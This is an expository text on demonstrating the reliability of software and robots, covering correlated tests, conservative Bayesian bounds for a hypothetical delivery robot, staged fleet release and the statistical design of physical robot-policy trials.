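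Another idea is redundancy, where three teams write the same program separately and the machine follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But failures tend not to be independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. For very reliable programs, testing can't show whether failures are independent, because joint failures are too rare. If versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will probably not include a joint failure.

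A third way to shorten testing is to run it faster than real time, which works for some software. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could reach the billion-hour standard after 1.3 years if testers could feed it ten inputs a second. This doesn't help with a robot that crosses streets, because physical crossings can't be sped up in the same way. Simulated crossings are quicker, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that simulated testing in general shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides if each outcome was correct.

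A developer's past successes give only limited assurance about its next product. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula by which an observer who starts with no opinion and sees ten out of ten products meet their targets should still give the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

This argument limits what anyone can know from testing before a system goes into service. It doesn't rule out very reliable systems. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, and people knew this from the record of a great many switches in use.

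In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure rate testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing the assessor can pay for. They reject a universal limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, which readers had often attributed to them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. When the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini's options include not using the system, or setting a less stringent requirement for its first years and openly treating that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

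### Correlated trials and the effective sample size

The following table shows how much a dirty camera, which affects every crossing on a delivery, can weaken a test. Suppose that the D2 fails only when its camera is dirty, and that the test covers 300 deliveries with ten crossings each, or 3,000 crossings in total. In each row, the robot fails in 1 crossing in 1,000 on average, so it does not meet its claim.

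| Deliveries with a dirty camera | Chance of failure at each crossing when dirty | Chance that the test finds no failure | Independent crossings that the 3,000 are worth | Crossings needed for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (failures are independent) | – | 5% | 3,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 14% | 1,960 | 4,590 |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | 55% | 600 | 14,980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 74% | 300 | 29,950 |

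The fourth column is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would give as much evidence. In the last row, the ten crossings in each delivery all succeed or all fail, so nine of them add no evidence. A bad robot therefore has a 74% chance of passing, although the tester believes the chance is 5%.

For tests with plenty of failures, statisticians use a general formula:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

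Here *m* is the number of trials in each group, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for identical outcomes. With ten crossings per delivery and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 crossings estimate the rate as precisely as 1,579 independent ones would. The formula describes the spread of an estimated rate rather than the chance of a test with no failures, so it gives about 1,590 for the second row of the table instead of 1,960.

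A tester can't estimate the correlation ρ from a test with no failures, because the estimate depends on how failures cluster. Without other evidence about ρ, the tester should assume the worst case and count only one random crossing from each delivery, so the test takes 2,995 deliveries.

Deliveries can share a fault too. If one D2 in 50 leaves the factory with a misaligned camera, a test on a single robot has a 98% chance of missing the problem, however many streets that robot crosses. Some shared conditions are hard to spot. Ladkin and Littlewood describe assessors whose client had assured them that some software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation without failures would not have exposed the dependency, because the GPS signal had always been present.

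### Test mix, missed failures, updates and stopping

A test also has to resemble real use. Suppose the D2 fails once in 10,000 crossings at traffic lights and once in 500 elsewhere, and that half of the crossings in real deliveries are at traffic lights. Its failure rate in real use is 1.05 per 1,000, just over the threshold. If 90% of the test crossings are at traffic lights, the failure rate during the test is 0.29 per 1,000, and the robot has a 42% chance of completing all 2,995 crossings without a failure.

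Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in testing and in later use follow an identical distribution, not just a similar one. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. The operating record shows no failures because it doesn't contain that combination. If a new user's inputs are otherwise the same but occasionally include it, the software will fail each time. The D2's random crossings from real deliveries meet the requirement for an identical distribution only as long as the deliveries don't change.

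The formulas assume that testers notice every failure. If the people who review the D2's videos miss one failure in five, a record of 2,995 apparently clean crossings supports a failure-rate limit of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000.

If the software is updated during the test, the earlier crossings count only if the team can show that the update made nothing worse. Suppose the D2 receives new software after 2,000 clean crossings and then completes another 995. Without that evidence, only the 995 count, and they support an upper limit of about 1 failure in 330 crossings. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm it might do.

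The last problem is that a tester may stop when the result looks good. A team might restart its count after every failure, perhaps with a small repair, and publish the first run of 2,995 crossings without a failure. Even if the repairs achieve nothing and the robot keeps failing at exactly 1 in 1,000 crossings, the team will get such a run after about 19,000 crossings on average, which a fleet could complete in four days.

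In a more innocent version, the team plans 2,995 crossings, has one failure, and extends the test to 4,742 because the table of exact bounds gives that number for one failure. Each number is correct for a test whose length the team fixed in advance. With the option to extend once, a robot at the threshold passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and with up to three extensions, about 11%. The team can avoid this by deciding beforehand how many crossings to run and how many failures to accept, or by using a test designed for repeated looks at the data (see the section on physical trials).

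## Counting evidence from before the test

The classical rule takes no account of what a robot's maker knew before the test. Even if the D2's engineers have verified its emergency stop, run its software through thousands of simulated streets and sold two earlier models that worked well, the D2 still needs 2,995 clean crossings, the same number as a robot with no earlier testing or track record.

An assessor can count such evidence using Bayesian inference. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test. Using Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies each probability by the chance that a robot with that failure rate would produce the test result, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The new probabilities form the *posterior*. If 95% of the posterior lies below 1 failure in 1,000 crossings, the assessor has 95% Bayesian confidence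 in the D2's claim.

### How the shape of the prior can decide the result

The prior can decide the result when a test produces no failures, although the data usually outweigh it after dozens of failures. Suppose two assessors both believe, from the D2's design and its predecessors, that there is an 80% chance that it fails only 1 time in 10,000. They differ about the other 20%, for which neither has any evidence. The first assumes that a bad D2 would fail 1 time in 100, and the second that it would fail slightly more than 1 time in 1,000. After 500 clean crossings, the first assessor is 99.8% confident in the claim and the second is 86% confident. The first assessor is more confident only because of a guess that a bad D2 would fail often enough to show it within 500 crossings.

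Mathematically convenient priors can imply much stronger guesses than they appear to. Assessors often use a beta distribution as the prior for a failure probability, with its mean at the rate they expect. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) examines such a prior with a mean of 1 in 1,000 and about the weight of ten trials. Half of its probability lies on failure rates below 1 in 10³¹, and 96% lies on rates below 1 in 1,000. With this prior, the D2 would satisfy its 95% claim before crossing any streets.

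Even priors that statisticians use to express ignorance lead to different test requirements. For the D2, a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, requires 2,994 clean crossings. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, requires about 1,920.

### Taking the worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids these guesses. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method finds the prior that fits them and gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, applied the idea to an expert's claim that might be wrong. Zhao and colleagues extended it to driverless cars, including tests with failures. Their version has four steps:

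1. Take the failure rate *p* from the claim. For the D2, p = 0.001.
2. Choose a stricter engineering goal, ε, that the developers tried to meet, such as ε = 0.0001.
3. State θ, the confidence before the test that the true rate is no higher than ε.
4. Among all priors that put probability θ on rates up to ε, find the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*.

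The theorem says that this worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ on a rate x₁, which is no higher than ε, and probability 1 − θ on a rate x₃, which is at or just above *p*, or higher if the test itself went badly. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

C = θ L(x₁) / [θ L(x₁) + (1 − θ) L(x₃)], where L(x) = x^k (1 − x)^(n − k)

When the test has no failures, x₁ = ε and x₃ = p, so

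C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The proof first replaces any prior with three points that give the same answer: one at or below ε, one between ε and *p*, and one above *p*. Probability on the middle point supports the claim, so the worst prior has none there. The proof then moves the other two points to where they reduce confidence in the claim the most. One goes to exactly ε, where a good robot is least likely to produce a clean test, and the other goes just above *p*, where a bad robot is most likely to produce one. The assessor therefore has to distinguish a robot that barely meets the goal from one that barely misses the claim.

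### The delivery robot

Setting C to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]

where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05.

| Confidence before the test that the D2 fails no more than 1 time in 10,000 (θ) | Clean crossings needed for 95% posterior confidence in fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

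An example with 1,000 robot designs shows where the 1,730 comes from. In it, 800 good designs fail once in 10,000 crossings and 200 bad ones fail once in 1,000. About 673 of the good designs and 35 of the bad ones would complete 1,730 crossings without a failure, so 95% of the designs that pass are good.

With θ = 0.5, the D2 needs more than the 2,995 clean crossings that the classical method requires. If 500 of the designs are good and 500 are bad, 25 of the bad ones will pass a test of 2,995 crossings. Only 371 of the good ones will pass, because even a good robot fails about one such test in four. So 93.7% of the designs that pass are good, just short of the target. If good robots never failed, 2,943 crossings would be enough. The two methods require the same number of crossings when θ is about 56%.

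"Confidence" means different things in the two methods, as described earlier. A D2 exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 clean crossings but an 18% chance of completing 1,730, so the shorter test is easier for a bad robot to pass. The Bayesian figure also depends on who calculates it. A regulator who started with θ = 0.5 would have only 83% confidence after the same 1,730 crossings. Anyone who publishes a Bayesian figure should therefore publish θ and ε with it.

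Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles an autonomous car must drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical rule requires 275 million.

### Failures, ceilings and false caution

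Under this method, a single failure adds many crossings to the test. Suppose hardware breakdowns mean that no D2 can fail less than once in a million crossings. If θ = 0.8 and the robot fails once, the worst prior places the 80% probability that the robot is good at that limit, where a failure is very unlikely. The test then needs about 8,470 crossings in total, compared with 4,742 under the classical rule. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues find that their method requires 79 billion miles, while the classical one requires 5 billion.

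If the assessor's only belief concerns a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the method cannot support a stricter claim, however many clean crossings the robot makes. More evidence from before the test can reduce the number of crossings needed. If the D2's assessor can also justify 90% confidence that the robot meets the 1-in-1,000 threshold, that number falls from 1,730 to about 900. As the assessor justifies more of the prior, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

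An assessor can't get the same protection from just any pessimistic prior, because the worst prior for one question may be too optimistic for another. Suppose the assessor wants the highest plausible *average* failure rate after 500 clean crossings, again with θ = 0.8. The worst prior for that question puts the other 20% at about 1 failure in 440 crossings. Reusing that prior to calculate confidence in the D2's claim gives 92%, although the true worst case is 86%.

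### Where the prior confidence can come from

The table shows that the amount of testing needed depends heavily on θ. An assessor who starts with θ at 95% needs no test, so an inflated θ can replace the test.

A track record is the best source. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their developers believed. Suppose 16 of 20 comparable robots met the goal of 1 failure in 10,000. The estimate of θ would be 0.8, but with only 20 robots, the 95% lower limit on the fraction is about 60%. At 60%, the D2 needs about 2,820 clean crossings, hardly fewer than the classical number. The record is also hard to obtain, because it takes about 30,000 clean crossings to establish that any one of those robots met the goal.

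Verified components, especially simple ones, can raise θ. For example, engineers can check a driverless car's backup braking system more thoroughly than its neural networks. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn that the benefit of such a backup depends on the vehicle it protects, so a figure from one vehicle does not carry over to another. The D2's emergency stop may prevent collisions, but a robot that stops too readily will still be in the road after 30 seconds, which also counts as a failure. Proof that the stop works would therefore support a high θ for a claim about collisions, but a much lower one for the claim about crossings.

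Clean simulated runs can also raise θ, to the extent that paired trials have shown that the simulator predicts the machine's behavior. The assessor has to fix θ before the test and can't use the same crossings both to raise θ and as the test.

All of this leaves a lot to judgement. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, advise assessors to write down every reason to doubt a safety argument, such as a hazard that the analysis left out, and to answer each one. They say that turning these doubts into a number is still a research topic. Past cases suggest caution, because even expensively verified software has had serious faults. In two examples from Bishop and colleagues, an early version of the Space Shuttle's software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control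 system was certain to destroy the rocket.

An assessor can calculate how many crossings are required for the lowest θ that a reasonable critic would defend. If the budget covers that many, the assessor doesn't need to settle the argument about θ.

### Failure logs without types

Conservative inference is conservative only with respect to the evidence it uses. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* what can happen when a log records a failure but not its type.

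One example is a safety monitor in a driverless car, which at each decision either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. It can raise a false alarm, with probability *P*, or miss a danger, with probability *Q*. An assessor wants 95% confidence that *P* + *Q* is below some limit. Before the test, the assessor is 90% confident that this total is no higher than about 1 in 10 billion, and certain that *P* and *Q* are each at least 1 in 10¹⁵.

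If the monitor makes no errors, leaving out the error types doesn't change the result. About 900 billion correct decisions are then enough to reach 95% confidence in a certain limit. If the monitor then fails once and the type of error is known, it needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain that confidence. An analysis that ignores the type gives a figure about 1,000 times lower.

The lower figure is less cautious than it looks, because the prior it uses is the worst one only for a log that doesn't record error types. Suppose the one error was a missed danger. A log without types records only one failure, which a good monitor could have produced with a false alarm. If the log records a missed danger, the assessor has to consider a good monitor whose rare errors are nearly all false alarms. Such a monitor would almost never miss a danger, so the miss is strong evidence that the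 monitor is bad. If the assessor can't rule out a good monitor that never misses, confidence falls to zero after the miss, and no number of correct decisions will restore it.

The effect is smaller for less extreme claims. Suppose a monitor has a claimed limit of 1 error in 1,000 decisions, 80% prior confidence in an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and a minimum rate of 1 in a million for each type of error. After one error of unknown type, the calculation requires about 7,790 decisions in total. If the error is known to be a missed danger, it requires about 9,400.

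Salako and Muhammad give a safe way to use an incomplete log. The assessor calculates the worst-case confidence for every possible combination of types and keeps the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. Recording the type of each failure would avoid the problem, but some errors are hard to classify afterwards. If the car brakes and no collision follows, reviewers have to work out what would have happened without braking before they can call it a false alarm.

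The paper also shows that if the assessor has some doubt that decisions are independent, the worst-case confidence rises at first as correct decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero. This happens because a very long record without errors could also come from a bad monitor that has met only easy conditions.

### Releasing a fleet in stages

A company can release a few machines, observe them, and use the record to justify releasing more, so it rarely has to prove at the start that its machines will be safe for their whole working lives. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this process for airliners. Flight tests might cover only about 1,000 flights, but they only need to support operating a small fleet for the first six months. The record from those months then supports operation for the next six.

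Bishop and colleagues calculate how large each step can be. The assessor starts with a confidence P₀ that the design has no fault that could ever cause a mishap, such as a collision. After *T* trips without a mishap, the chance of another *kT* trips without one is at least the smallest value, over all *y* from 0 to 1, of

[P₀ + (1 − P₀) y^(k + 1)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) y]

Here *y* is the chance that a faulty design would have got through the first *T* trips. The method uses the worst-case *y* because nobody knows how bad the fault might be.

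| Next stage, compared with all operation so far | Prior confidence (P₀) needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50% |
| Half as much | 72% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

Small steps therefore need only moderate prior confidence, but for a step 100 times as large as the record, nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the first trip.

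A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, with P₀ = 0.92. Those 120 vehicle-months of experience support another 600, which would last the five vehicles ten years. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the 600 last about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the allowance never falls below 15.4 months, and it grows again as long as no mishap occurs.

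A single mishap invalidates the argument, because it proves that the design has a fault. The method therefore suits events that a good machine should never cause during the period. It would not suit the D2's claim, because even a D2 that fails only once in 10,000 crossings has a 39% chance of at least one failure in 5,000. The D2's maker could use the method for collisions and keep the count of all failures as a separate claim. Changes to the machine or its surroundings cause the same problem as in a classical test. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), covered in a later section, extends conservative inference to changed surroundings.

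A serious objection is that the first users carry most of the risk. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, and the other 10% on 1 flight in 100. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which group it belongs to has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident on that flight. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the safety claim is wrong, so claiming an even lower accident rate would hardly reduce it.

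The risk falls slowly as the record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system for which an assessor has 80% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000. The worst-case risk on the next mission falls to 1 in 10,000 only after 1,000 failure-free missions. Staged release limits how many people face the early risk, but it doesn't lower the risk for each of them. Unlike test passengers, pedestrians in the Harbour district can't choose whether to accept that risk.

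A fallback claim does protect early users, because it sets a weaker limit on the failure rate that holds even if the main claim is wrong. Suppose the D2's maker is 80% confident that the robot fails at most once in 10,000 crossings, but knows nothing about its failure rate if that claim is wrong. The worst-case chance of failure at the first crossing is then about 1 in 5. If trials on a closed course have ruled out any rate above 1 in 100, that chance falls to about 1 in 480.

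## Running physical trials on robots

The bounds and sample sizes in the earlier sections hold only if the trials are independent, resemble real use and record every failure. With a physical robot, meeting these conditions depends on how people run the test. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) ran a shirt-folding policy 20 times from four starting arrangements, and it succeeded 13 times. After the lab was reorganised, the same policy failed all eight of its runs from the same four arrangements. If the reorganisation had made no difference, all 13 successes would fall in the first 20 runs by chance only about once in 480 times.

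### Rules to write before the first trial

The tester first freezes the version of the whole system, including the policy's weights, the control software, the gripper, the camera positions and the code that rescales sensor readings, because changing any of these can change the success rate. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) report 1,800 physical trials at the Toyota Research Institute and conclude that choices such as how to rescale the data often matter more than the design of the neural network. After the trials, they found that a coding error had rescaled some of their training data wrongly. Repeating the trials would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect in simulation.

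The tester then writes down what counts as success. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. A better criterion would have required all the ice to be in the sink and the cup to be upright on the table. The team recommends that one person write the criterion and another score the runs, because an outsider is more likely to notice gaps in the wording. The criterion also has to cover the result, not just the movements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot can perform every motion of washing a cup without getting it clean.

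The success criterion should also include a time limit. The Toyota operators stopped a run when the robot succeeded, became dangerous, or had made no progress for a while. Under that rule, one policy turned a mug upright in 88% of runs. When the researchers applied the shorter time limit from their simulator to the same recordings, the policy's success rate fell to 50%.

To support a claim about performance in use, the tester describes the operational profile (which objects, where, in what light) and uses a random number generator to draw each trial's starting conditions from it. In the full shirt-folding test, one policy succeeded in 18 of 25 runs across five starting arrangements. It succeeded in all 15 runs from three of the arrangements but only 3 of 10 from the other two. A tester who chose the arrangements by hand could therefore have reported a success rate of 30% or 100%, depending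 on the choice.

### Running, resetting and logging

When a test compares several policies, the order of the runs matters. If policy A runs in the morning and policy B in the afternoon, a difference in sunlight can look like a difference in skill. The Toyota team grouped its trials into bundles. In each bundle, every policy ran once from the same starting arrangement, in random order. The operators did not know which policy was running, so their hopes for a new design could not influence when they stopped a run or how they scored it.

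Between runs, the operator has to restore the scene. The Toyota operators used a screen that laid the live camera view over a picture of the intended arrangement, and moved the objects until the two matched. The method worked well for flat scenes, but tall objects looked distorted. Operators sometimes put an object in the wrong place, used a similar but wrong object, or left one out. Food and liquids were especially hard to reset.

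The log should include every trial that started, with its video, its starting arrangement and the reason it ended. Suppose a robot succeeds in 38 of 50 completed runs, and the operator aborts eight more because the arm is about to hit the table. If the tester leaves out the aborted runs, the success rate is 76%, with a 95% lower bound of about 64%. If they count as failures, the rate is 66% and the bound about 54%. The tester can exclude runs aborted for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as a power cut, but should list the acceptable reasons in advance and publish how many runs each one removed.

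Scorers make mistakes as well. At Toyota, a second group of people re-scored about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure 2.3% of the time. That error rate hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 60% and 80%. If the claim is fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs, scoring errors could outnumber the real failures, so at least two people would need to check each video.

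Describing each failure is worth the extra effort. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray, which succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. In most of its failures, the first policy did not grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked the bar up every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. An engineer could not tell from the success rates alone which fault to fix.

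### A lower bound for one policy

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a policy that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which put the lower bound on its success rate at 64.1% with 95% confidence. When a second red object was in view, it succeeded in only 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could therefore accept the robot in the first setting but not in the second.

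Their bound refines the Clopper-Pearson bound from the earlier section, which gives 64.0% and 2.8% for the same data. Clopper-Pearson is slightly too cautious because the number of successes can only be a whole number. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the confidence level exactly 95%. With 50 trials, their bound is on average at most about 12 percentage points below the true success rate, whatever that rate is.

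The disadvantage is that the bound depends on a random number, so two analysts with the same data can publish different bounds. For 38 successes in 50 trials, the bound can fall anywhere between 64.0% and 66.2%. An analyst who tried several random numbers and kept the best result would lose the guarantee. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound is usually better for a figure that other people have to check.

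### From a published success rate to a bound

Suppose a company announces that its humanoid robot picks and packs car parts on a production line with 96% success. A reader first needs the number of attempts to calculate a bound on the robot's true success rate.

| Attempts | Successes | Lower bound on the success rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 82.4% |
| 50 | 48 | 87.9% |
| 100 | 96 | 91.1% |
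| 500 | 480 | 94.2% |

The reader also needs to know what counted as one attempt. If an attempt was a single part, and failures are independent, the robot would pack only about 66% of ten-part boxes without a failure. If an attempt was a whole box of ten, the success rate per part would be about 99.6%.

The remaining questions are about the protocol. Did a run count as a success if a worker helped, or if the robot needed three tries? Did aborted runs count? Who chose the parts and their positions? The number of robots, shifts and production lines also matters, because the bounds in the table would be too high for 500 attempts that share the same lighting and calibration.

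### Comparing two policies

A comparison takes more trials than most people expect, because both success rates are uncertain. The usual formula for the number of trials of each policy is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the true success rates and p̄ is their average. The constants set a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, as in the comparison with human drivers, but 1.96 replaces 1.645 because either policy could be better.

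| True success rates | Trials of each policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

Robotics papers commonly report 10 to 60 trials per policy. If two policies have true success rates of 60% and 70%, a statistical test with 50 trials of each would detect the difference only about 18% of the time.

Running both policies from the same starting arrangements can reduce the number of trials needed. Only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails show which is better. If the outcomes are unrelated, 46% of pairs will differ, and the test still needs about 360 pairs. But often the same arrangements are hard for both policies. If only 20% of pairs differ (15% in favour of the better policy and 5% in favour of the other), about 155 pairs are enough. An analyst who compares only the two totals, and not the results within each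 pair, loses this advantage.

### The Toyota evaluation

The Toyota trials tested whether a policy performs better if it trains on many tasks before it specialises in one. Barreiros and colleagues pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, then trained it further on each test task. They compared the resulting policies with policies trained on the test task alone. The physical tests covered three short tasks from the pretraining data and five long new ones, such as coring and slicing an apple. Each policy ran 50 times per task in each set of conditions.

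Across all tasks, the pretrained and specialised policies did better than the single-task policy. They put a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table in 82% of runs, against 44% for the single-task policy. They turned the mug upright in 88% of runs, against 84%, but that difference is too small to distinguish the policies with 50 runs each. Success rates showed a difference between the policies on only two of the five long tasks, while a checklist of completed steps showed one on four. The single-task policy never succeeded in setting a breakfast table, and a pretrained policy did significantly better on that task with only 15% of the task's demonstrations.

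These results are good evidence about pretraining, but the success rates are weak evidence of how either policy would perform in a kitchen. The team deliberately made the tasks hard enough for success rates of around 50%, where differences are easiest to see, and avoided unfamiliar conditions in which most runs would fail. The analysis also doesn't account for luck in training, which can make one copy of a policy better than another trained in the same way. This weakens the conclusion about training methods, though it would not affect a claim about one frozen version. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics studies may be measuring noise because they include too few trials.

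### Stopping early without cheating

Physical trials are slow, so testers like to stop once the difference between two policies looks clear. This raises the false positive rate. A tester who checks the results at ten evenly spaced points, using a 5% significance level each time, will declare a difference between two equally good policies about 19% of the time.

One solution is to treat the test as a running bet against the null hypothesis, which here is that the new policy is no better than the old one. A gambler starts with £1 and bets a share ξ of the current fortune on the new policy in each pair of trials:

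X₍ₙ₊₁₎ = Xₙ [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Xₙ is the fortune after *n* pairs, and r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, 1 for success and 0 for failure. With ξ = 0.5, the fortune grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. A starting fortune of £1 grows to £25.63 after the new policy has eight wins and no losses.

If the new policy is no better, the bet is fair at best, so the average fortune can't rise above £1. At most 1 in 20 such gamblers can ever reach £20, because if more did and stopped there, the average would exceed £1. The tester can therefore check the fortune after every pair and stop when it reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the new policy is better. The share ξ can change during the test, as long as the tester sets it before seeing the next result. For success rates of 60% and 70%,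 the best share is about 0.22, and the fortune reaches £20 after roughly 280 pairs on average.

A bet of this kind remains valid however long the test runs, but that protection requires some extra trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called STEP for testers who can set a maximum number of trials in advance. Before the test, a computer works out which combinations of successes should end the test after each pair of trials. STEP spreads the 5% chance of error evenly over all the permitted trials. The paper applied STEP to completed hardware tests to see when it would have stopped them.

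| Comparison on hardware | Success rates | Trials run with each | Trials STEP needed with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with the policies Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

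The ranges in the first two rows depend on the maximum number of trials, which varied from 50 to 500. Raising the maximum added only a few trials, so a tester can safely set it high. If the true rates in the carrot tests matched the observed rates, the tester would need a maximum of about 500 trials per policy.

STEP also needed fewer trials than other sequential tests in some cases. In a simulated comparison over three tasks, it stopped after 392 trials per policy, while two older methods took 554 and 578. All of these tests assume that the trials are independent. The 50 towel trials repeated five starting arrangements ten times each, so they show that the extra training helped with those five but are weaker evidence that it helps with others.

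### Using partial progress

Under success-or-failure scoring, a robot that slices an apple but drops the knife at the end gets the same score as one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduced N-SCORE, which lets the running bet use any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of steps completed, instead of only 0 or 1. The method adjusts the stake as results arrive.

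For the five long tasks from the Toyota evaluation, the original design used 500 physical trials. STEP would have needed 376 using only success or failure, and N-SCORE would have needed 286 using partial progress. For the apple task, N-SCORE reached a decision after 29 trials of each policy, while STEP had not reached one after 50. An older betting method that used the same partial-progress scores needed only 260 trials, so most of the reduction came from the more detailed scores.

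The paper's proof supports the claim that if the new policy is no better, the test has at most a 5% chance of declaring it better. The paper words its guarantee differently, as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better once the test has declared it better, which is a different claim.

Scoring by partial progress can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose one policy always stops after five of six steps, while another finishes the task 70% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The first averages 83% and the second 70%, although only the second ever finishes. A tester making a claim about completed tasks should use partial progress to choose between designs during development, then count successes to support the claim.

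### Shared and automated test sites

A single laboratory can test only a few rooms, objects and tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads testing across seven universities that use the same model of robot arm, gripper and cameras. A central server sends an evaluator two policies without identifying them. The evaluator chooses any scene and task, runs both policies from closely matched starting conditions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and says which was better and why.

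The server turns these preferences into a ranking. The standard approach is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each policy has an ability θ and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

If A's ability is one unit higher than B's, A wins about 73% of comparisons. The model assumes that every comparison happens under the same conditions, but RoboArena's evaluators choose different tasks. A task that is too easy or too hard provides little information about either policy. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the difficulty of the task and for each policy's strength on different groups of tasks. They compared seven policies in 612 pairings. The resulting ranking was then compared with a reference ranking based on running every policy on every task, and it was closer to the reference than the ranking from a conventional centralised test was.

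RoboArena standardises the robot and the procedure, but not the scenes, the lighting or the evaluators' reasons for preferring one policy. That variety makes its ranking more informative about general ability. The ranking can't provide a failure rate for a particular use, because evaluators pick tasks that interest them instead of drawing them from an operational profile. Distinguishing between policies may also take many comparisons. N-SCORE re-analysed the progress scores of four policies and found that separating all four took 1,419 trials.

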